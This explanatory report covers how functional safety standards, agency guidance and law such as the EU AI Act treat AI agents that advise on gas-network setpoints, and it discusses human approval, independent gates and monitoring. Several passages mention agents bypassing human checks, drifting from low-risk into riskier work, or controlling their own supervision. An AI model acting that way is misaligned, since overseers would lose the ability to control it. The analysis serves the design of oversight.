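IEC 61508 requires software developers to show that they worked in a way that prevents and catches design mistakes, rather than to calculate a failure rate, because software does not wear out. The result is a systematic capability, a grade from SC 1 to SC 4. A component graded SC 2 can serve in safety functions up to SIL 2 if its user follows the safety manual. Two SC 2 components can together count as SC 3, provided they are sufficiently independent and the function fails only when both have a fault. An ungraded agent cannot count toward a higher grade in this way.

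Part 3 of the standard covers software. Its tables list techniques for each stage of development, with a recommendation for each SIL. These are a few entries from the 2010 edition, and an owner should check them against the standard.

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular design | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
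| Formal (mathematical) methods for the specification | No advice | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Software that reconfigures itself after a fault | No advice | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | No advice | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The standards strongly advise against techniques marked "not recommended" but don't ban them. Developers who use one, or who omit a highly recommended technique, must justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement.

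The last row concerns programs that would work out their own response to a fault while running, which is a different job from recommending gas pressures. Its title mentions only fault correction, and it appears among methods for handling faults. People sometimes cite the row as a rule against AI in general. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) takes this view and lists the properties that AI may compromise, such as correctness against the specification, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design.

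The narrow reading probably doesn't help the station's owner much. The listed concerns apply to most learned components, and the rest of Part 3 is designed for code that programmers write from a specification. An agent to which this row did not apply would still fail many of the others.

IEC 61508 also accepts some components on their operating record, but only if their function is clearly restricted and specified. "Assists operators" is neither. The record must also apply to the configuration in use, so if a vendor updated its model every few months, the record from earlier versions would repeatedly stop counting.

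### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, addresses this gap. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements for a product to meet. It presents its classification scheme only as an example.

The scheme first assigns a usage level according to what the AI does. The examples from the pressure station are invented.

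| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the station |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to close the shutdown valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | A neural network looks for signs that the shutdown valve is sticking |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes the trip's code |
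| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model writes the code for a display of the trip's status |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An agent's setpoints change how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and cannot affect it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | An isolated chatbot answers questions about old invoices |

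The technology class depends on how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties safety requires. Existing functional safety standards are enough for class I. Class II also requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, existing standards are not sufficient even with additional methods.

A model's class depends largely on where its parameters came from. If engineers set them by hand, others can review their reasoning and the model can be class I. A model with learned parameters may also be class I if engineers can analyse and verify the parameters afterwards, but those of a large neural network are usually too complex for that. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a network may be class I while the network itself is class II or III.

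At levels A to C, ISO/IEC considers existing methods sufficient for class I and calls for additional requirements for class II. It knew of no sufficient methods for class III when it published the report. At level D, existing ways of reducing risk are enough for any class, because the safety claim does not rely on the AI. Only level D allows a model to keep learning while in use.

### Four designs for the pressure station

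TR 5469 does not classify gas-pressure advisers, so the placements below are judgements. They assume that no design is part of the trip and that each influences the setpoint.

| Design | Class | Usage level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula written by an engineer | I | C | Existing standards are enough |
| Small neural network, trained before use | I or II | C | May need additional verification |
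| Language-model agent that only advises | III | C, or arguably D with a separate gate | No accepted methods at C; at D, the safeguards carry the claim |
| Language-model agent that issues commands | III | C, or arguably D with a separate gate | The same, but no person can catch an error |

Engineers can work out every output of the two-neuron network in the earlier proof, so it might be class I. A network with 300 neurons would need verification tools and separate tests for unusual conditions, which suggests class II.

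The choice between levels C and D matters most for the language-model agents. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns level D to AI that helps operators understand how hydrogen is spreading, because an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function. The pressure station similarly keeps its agent separate from its trip.

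However, TR 5469's example of level C is AI that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system. The station's agent adds 0.2 demands a year, so a strict reading puts it at level C even if it never communicates with the trip. I think the strict reading is better, because the trip's required PFD depends directly on that demand rate.

The owner could make a reasonable case for level D by adding the separate gate described earlier, which fails one time in 200. If technicians test it yearly, the formula PFD ≈ λτ/2 gives a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 a year. Even if every recommendation were dangerous, the agent would cause only about 0.01 demands a year, because the first dangerous setpoint to get through would reveal that the gate had failed. Added to the controller's 0.1 failures a year, that would require the trip to have a PFD of about 9.1×10⁻⁴.

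This argument holds only if the gate has no design fault and technicians repair it before the agent resumes. It also covers only excess pressure, not a shortage of gas.

If the owner has never counted human approval as reducing risk, an agent that issues commands gets the same classification as one that advises, because the calculation already assumes in both cases that every dangerous setpoint reaches the gate. ISO/IEC also warns that human supervision may not reduce the risk enough and can even add to it, as when a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from a car that is driving slowly because of it. It suggests giving the supervisor a separate tool that predicts the outcome of each choice. At the station, this could be a pipe model that shows the pressure at dawn for the proposed setpoint.

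The agent is harder to classify if its owner claims that it reduces risk, perhaps by checking operators' setpoints. Level C can include AI that reduces risk further, but only if the risk would stay acceptable when the AI fails. If the owner buys a less reliable trip because the agent is there, that condition is not met, and level A seems more accurate.

### The draft third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 is not yet in force. National committees voted on a draft in spring 2025, and the final text of Part 3 entered formal approval in June 2026. IEC still lists Parts 1 and 3 as in development. It gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on both and shows no results.

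*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a notice from BSI, Britain's national standards body, gives the draft scope of Part 1. Under this draft, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope does not extend the standard to class III software itself.

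The standard would therefore offer no way to claim a SIL for Class III software. An owner could still use it at level D, where other equipment provides the safety, but would need a different kind of argument to use it inside a safety function. IET explains that British regulators allow a "first principles approach" where no standard or recognised code exists, but it recommends precaution when consequences are severe and uncertainty remains. Using a language model in the trip would be very hard to justify on that basis.

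The draft scope of Part 3 is less clear. In BSI's version, the sentence on AI is grammatically incomplete, names all three classes, and attaches no condition to class II. This looks more like a drafting error than a decision to admit class III, but confirming that will require the published text.

A note in the Part 1 draft allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its agent runs on hardware suitable for SIL 3, even though this would be evidence only about the processor and not about the setpoints the agent recommends.

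The draft also treats the approver and the approval screen differently. A person can be part of a safety-related system, but Part 1 does not cover human factors in detail. Part 3 covers safety-related software, including the software for human-computer interfaces. If an owner made approval part of such a system, the screen's software would have to meet Part 3's requirements, but most of the evidence about the approver would have to come from other sources.

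TS 22440, on which class II depends, is also unfinished. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC registered the first two parts as projects in May 2024, and DIN lists both as planned documents, with Part 1 in its German project entry *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 has reached the committee-draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 appears in early 2027 as expected, its rule for class II may refer to requirements that are not yet available.

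### Nuclear power and aviation

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes AI as "banned" at high integrity levels under IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear plant software, and DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. "Banned" seems too strong for DO-178C, which does not name AI. But it does require developers to trace code to written requirements, which nobody can do for the individual weights of a neural network.

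In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI. The regulators recommend managing AI according to how autonomous it is and how serious its failure would be, and they recognise that nuclear standards specific to AI will take time. The principles do not set an acceptable failure rate for learned components or provide a way to certify them.

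The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved closer to detailed rules. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The proposal covers machine learning from data and leaves more autonomous systems for later. An owner should check what EASA has adopted since.

Under the nuclear principles, an agent would face the most scrutiny if its errors could cause a serious accident. EASA's proposal also gives developers specific tasks, such as managing training data. The station's agent would resemble the systems in EASA's assistance category, but a gas network could not rely on aviation rules to certify it. Neither approach provides an established way to put a general-purpose language model in charge of a safety function.

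### What an assessor could certify now

The trip is the easiest part of the station to certify because it uses conventional sensors, logic and valves, and the assessor can check its failure rates, proof tests and common-cause failures with established methods. The agent affects this assessment mainly by changing how often the trip has to act (the demand rate).

An assessor could also certify the gate, if its developers followed the software rules from the start. A gate that accepts only setpoints between 1.2 and 1.8 bar has a short specification, and boundary tests cover nearly all of its behaviour. A suitable claim would be that it "blocks setpoints outside the configured range, with systematic capability SC 2". The certificate would not cover whether 1.2 bar is a sensible setpoint for the operating conditions at a given time.

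If the gate and the agent share a computer, the developers must also show that the agent cannot interfere with the gate. An annex in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 covers this under separate headings for spatial and temporal independence. Spatial independence means the agent cannot overwrite the gate's memory, and temporal independence means it cannot use up the processor time the gate needs. A separate small controller would probably be cheaper to certify than a machine that also runs a language model.

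An assessor can certify hardware in the same way. The draft of Part 1 can apply to a single part of a safety function, but it provides no final SIL statement for that part.

An assessor could also audit the vendor's development process, including its version control, staff competence and handling of reported faults. The audit would help a buyer judge whether the vendor works in an orderly way, but it would not give the agent a systematic capability, because no accepted set of methods for class III software leads from a good process to a safe result.

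### Who may assess each level

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent as the integrity level rises. Its requirements for assessing the design of a safety system and its software are minimums, which an owner should confirm in Part 1 before appointing an assessor.

| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A person who did not work on the design |
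| SIL 2 | An independent person, or an independent department for novel or complex designs |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation for novel or complex designs |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

An independent organisation does not have to be a commercial certification body, although owners often hire one. IEC 61511 sets a simpler minimum for process plant. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team.

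The station's trip falls in SIL 3 once controller failures are included. Its design is conventional, so an independent department might be enough to assess it. An outside organisation would be the safer choice for a SIL 3 gate that predicts pressures across the town, because few departments have assessed anything like it. According to IEC, the draft third edition adds more detailed requirements on competence and on the independence of people who carry out safety assurance.

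A formally independent assessor also needs the right knowledge. Someone who has certified valves for 20 years may not know that a changed instruction can alter a language model's advice, and an AI specialist may not notice that the gate's sensor shares a power supply with the agent. The station would probably need both kinds of expert on the assessment team.

### Why a model update reopens the assessment

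Under IEC 61508, anyone who modifies a safety-related system must first analyse the impact of the change, then repeat development from the earliest stage it affects. If a programmer corrects a unit conversion in one module of the gate, the analysis can show which other modules use the result. The developers retest those modules and have a reason not to retest the rest. The draft third edition adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken anything that worked before.

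Engineers cannot use this shortcut after a model update, because retraining can change every weight in a neural network and they cannot identify a part that is unaffected. The owner therefore has to repeat the tests. One copy of an agent as slow as GridMind's would need nine to 32 days to run 30,000 trials, so if the vendor updated its model monthly, the next version might arrive before the owner had finished testing the last one. Running copies in parallel would shorten the trials, but engineers would still have to investigate the failures.

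IET recommends configuration control for data, AI algorithms, third-party code and tools, as well as ordinary hardware and software. For an agent, this has to include its written instructions. Continuous learning is harder to control. ISO/IEC warns that it undermines earlier verification because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined.

A model update can affect the assessment of equipment that hasn't changed. Suppose a new model makes dangerous recommendations at a rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the station has no separate gate and takes no credit for human approval. The agent would then place two demands a year on the trip instead of 0.2, moving it from low-demand to high-demand mode. The trip's requirement would change from a PFD of 5×10⁻⁴ to a failure rate of about 1.1×10⁻⁸ per hour, close to the boundary of SIL 4.

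With the separate gate, the agent would still cause at most about 0.01 demands a year after the same update. The impact analysis would have to confirm that the gate, its limits and its connections are unchanged, and that the new agent has no other way to reach the valve. For excess pressure, the owner could then accept the update without reopening the assessment of the trip. The new model's advice on freezing mornings would still need testing.

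## Rules that require human approval

The draft safety standards leave most questions about the approver open, and some governments and companies have begun to write their own rules on human control of AI. These rules often call for a "human in the loop", which can mean that a person must approve each action before it happens, be able to intervene, or be answerable for the result.

An operator at the pressure station already approves each action, because the control system holds every setpoint until they accept it. To let a person intervene, the owner could add a switch that turns the agent off and returns the station to a fixed setpoint of 1.5 bar. To make someone answerable, the owner could name the manager who decided to use the agent and keep records that let investigators reconstruct each decision.

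A rule can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. An operator who approves every setpoint may have no authority to switch the agent off, and one who has a switch may not have time to use it. In the earlier example, the outlet pressure can rise by 0.01 bar a second, so it could go from 1.5 bar to the trip's limit of 2.4 bar in 90 seconds, which is too fast for someone who needs five minutes to respond. A manager can also be fully answerable for an accident that nobody had a chance to prevent.

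### What the security agencies advise

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote the main guidance for operational technology with seven other agencies from the United States and allied countries. The NSA announced it on 3 December 2025 and listed a human in the loop for critical decisions among its key measures (NSA, 2025). The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. They also advise against using language models for safety decisions and call for fallbacks to conventional automation or manual control.

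The agencies use "human in the loop" broadly. For a system that only advises, it can mean putting recommendations through the plant's existing process for managing changes. For AI that updates control logic, it means points at which a person can step in, triggered by a safety threshold, another sensor's reading or a change in the plant's state. Neither arrangement requires a person to approve every action. But the agencies also write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

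The agencies state that their document does not impose requirements or override existing legal duties, so an owner does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

The agencies also warn that relying too much on AI can erode operators' skills, yet they list keeping people trained as a benefit of human oversight. Both can be true only if overseers do some of the work themselves. More usefully, the agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses.

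A few months later, on 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance specific to agents. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), was written with five American, Canadian, British and New Zealand agencies and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It recommends that a person approve any high-impact action in advance, and that the system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval. An agent that decided when to ask for approval would control its own supervision. The gate in the Greek control-room prototype avoids this because it uses fixed software to determine which tools need approval.

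The examples of actions that need approval are resetting systems, opening outgoing network connections and deleting critical records. These come from ordinary computing, and the agencies refer owners back to the December guidance for governance in operational technology. A gas network operator would have to write its own list, which might include raising a setpoint, bypassing a trip and postponing a proof test.

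This advice contains some tension, since an agent that does only low-risk work should have few high-impact actions to submit. The agencies seem to intend approval partly to stop an agent from moving from low-risk tasks into riskier ones. If so, choosing the gas pressure for a town may be unsuitable work for an agent even with an approver, and owners who cite the guidance to support an approval step may be overlooking this limit.

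For the highest-stakes actions, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend requiring agreement among several agents as well as human approval. Language models make so many of the same errors that this agreement would probably add less assurance than it appears to. Their advice to test whether an agent can bypass its human checks seems more valuable.

The agencies also acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentioned live monitoring, alerts and ways to interrupt or halt an agent, which all support intervention. But monitoring, like approval, can fail when people can't keep up. The failures that Reid and colleagues examine in their August report for the Australian government include oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene.

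### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act is binding, and many of its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The account below follows the 2024 text, updated only for the new start dates. A 2026 amendment also changed other provisions, so owners should check the consolidated version.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Use in a gas network therefore does not make an agent high-risk unless the agent is intended as a safety component.

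Article 3 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. The station's agent has no safety function, but a bad setpoint could endanger people, so the definition seems to cover it. A recital, which helps interpret the law but creates no duties, suggests a narrower reading. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples include systems for monitoring water pressure.

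A vendor could argue that an adviser that sets pressures to reduce leakage is not a safety component, because it does not directly protect anyone and the trip would stop excess pressure anyway. But the trip does nothing when the agent leaves a town without heating. An agent that checks operators' setpoints for danger is much more clearly a safety component, and so, probably, is one that decides which alarms operators see first.

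Article 14 sets the requirements for human oversight. The provider, usually the vendor, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
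- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The listed powers let people understand the system and intervene, but they don't oblige anyone to approve each output. The same article does impose such a duty for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, but not for infrastructure. With some exceptions, no one may act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

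An owner could still choose an approval step to comply, but the article sets no numerical threshold for "effectively". It does not settle whether an operator who misses most of the dangerous recommendations is overseeing the system effectively. The safe halt is easy for an agent that only advises, because it can stop making recommendations, but if an agent that controls a grid halts, something else has to take over.

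Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a utility that uses a high-risk system must assign human oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes closer to making someone answerable, though other laws mostly determine who pays or goes to court after an accident.

Article 43 lets providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. The vendor checks its quality management, technical documents and plans for monitoring the system in use, then declares that the system complies. A utility that builds an agent for its own use counts as the provider and would assess its own work. By contrast, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires an assessor who did not work on the design, even at SIL 1. A buyer should therefore not treat a vendor's declaration under the Act as independent evidence that the agent is safe.

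The amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in service generally come under these duties only after a significant change to their design. That gives vendors a reason to install agents early, although an agent whose model changes every few months may not stay exempt for long.

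### Electricity, nuclear power and US states

No US federal rule appears to require grid operators to approve each recommendation from an AI system. The mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid require certified operators in control rooms and hold grid companies responsible for acting when the system is in danger. They also allow a great deal of automation, such as control systems that adjust generators every few seconds to balance supply and demand, and relays that disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second. The existing grid could not run if people had to approve every automatic action.

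Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's operating rules (10 CFR 50.54), only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls. Anyone who operates other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. The rule long predates AI agents, but an agent that sent commands to such equipment would presumably need the same consent. Operators are answerable for the consent they give, because the Commission can suspend or revoke their licences. However, reactors also have automatic shutdown systems that work without anyone's consent. The Commission has been rewriting its regulations under a 2025 executive order, so plant owners should check the current text.

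State laws mostly require less. Under Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure must adopt a risk management policy, but a person does not have to approve the system's actions. New York's recent order to utilities requires only an inventory of AI uses.

A California bill, SB 833, would have gone much further by requiring state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor an AI system in real time and approve its proposed actions before they took effect. The bill did not become law in 2025. Its wording was probably too broad, since it barely distinguished a proposal to open a dam's gates from one to reschedule an inspection.

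### Whether Amazon required senior sign-off

Companies can introduce approval rules much faster than legislators can, and people often cite Amazon as an example. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report from March 2026 that senior engineers at Amazon would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The newspaper cited an internal email that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, sent after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon replied that it has no such requirement.

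*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the incidents originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. CNBC reported that Treadwell had also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

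Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times has corrected some of its initial claims.

This evidence is too weak to cite the sign-off rule as fact. The newspapers saw documents about what managers intended, and Amazon's denial is specific. The reports and the denial could both be accurate if managers proposed the rule and then dropped or softened it. "Controlled friction" could also mean slower releases or automatic checks, without an extra approver.

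A separate case at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, has firmer support. The Financial Times linked a December 2025 disruption to one service in one region to an AI coding agent. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed an engineer's mistake in configuring access rights, which it said could have happened with any tool. But The Stack reports that Amazon afterwards introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", without specifying who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. This human check concerns access to live systems and may not apply to each action taken there.

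The one shopping-site incident that involved AI is more relevant to a control room. Amazon says an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A person was therefore already deciding whether to act on the AI's advice. A senior engineer's approval would have helped only if that engineer knew the wiki was out of date or checked another source. Amazon also says its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have, which is a reason to limit how much any one change can affect, as the gate does at the pressure station.

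### The case against approval rules, and the replies

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies nevertheless make flawed systems look acceptable, so an agency can adopt one without showing that it suits the decision. Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the algorithm is adopted.

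The experiments on automation bias and approval fatigue support the first part of this argument fairly well. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it requires showing that owners would have refused the system without an approval rule. Green also wrote about government decisions, where a wrong result may never come to light and no separate trip limits the damage. Still, his worry could come true in a plant. In the simplest version of the station's calculation, an untested credit for approval lowered the trip's requirement from SIL 3 to SIL 2, which would let the owner buy a less reliable trip.

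The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an accident tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. The operator protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame went to the operators even though their control panel did not show that a relief valve had stuck open. Its light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

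Something similar could happen at the pressure station. If the agent and the operator both relied on a faulty flow meter, the approval log would show the operator's name beside 2.3 bar and nothing about the meter. The agencies' advice to assign responsibility clearly would make this worse if owners assigned it all to the approver. The people who chose the agent, set the number of approval requests and decided which instruments the operator could see should answer for those choices.

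Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) offer a partial defence of human approval in *Humans in the Loop*. They point out that the law places people in automated systems for many reasons besides correcting errors, such as taking over when the system fails, bearing responsibility or slowing things down. On this view, an approver who catches few errors might still serve a purpose. They argue that lawmakers should therefore decide which role a person should play and give that person the means to play it.

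One purpose of human approval is to supply context that the agent lacks. The station's operator may know that a repair crew is working on a main tonight because the foreman has just phoned. The agent cannot allow for work that nobody has entered in its data, and no owner will enter everything. This seems the best reason to keep an approver, and an owner can test whether it holds by recording how often operators refuse a recommendation because of information missing from the agent's data.

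Legal accountability is a weaker reason to require approval. Courts and regulators need a person or company to hold responsible, but a chief engineer can be responsible for an automatic shutoff valve without approving each closure. The argument supports naming a responsible person with enough authority to change or remove the agent.

Delay can also be useful. If a request has to wait ten minutes, readings from other instruments may show that it is wrong, and the agent cannot make a string of changes before anyone notices. A timer would be a cheaper way to create the same pause, but only a person can use that time to phone someone about the request. During an overload on a power grid, a ten-minute delay could cause the blackout that the recommendation was meant to prevent.

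None of these replies requires approval of every action, and experts increasingly doubt that approving every action is possible. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a consensus report on AI safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its companion report on agents concludes that people cannot approve each action as agents take on longer chains of work, and that such approval is already under strain. It notes that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to a person, and that Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a central weakness. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this fatigue. Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but interrupt the agent more often, so some of their supervision seems to shift from approving actions to intervening.

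The contributors favour graduated autonomy, in which an owner relaxes approval requirements as an agent shows it is reliable. Much of their evidence comes from companies that sell agents and would benefit from fewer approval prompts, and most of it concerns software, where mistakes are often easier to reverse than in a gas network. At the pressure station's original pace of 2,000 recommendations a year, an agent would need about 15 years without a dangerous recommendation to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are dangerous. An owner could drop approval much sooner for small changes that the gate and the trip keep within safe limits, because that decision would depend on those two safeguards, which engineers can test.
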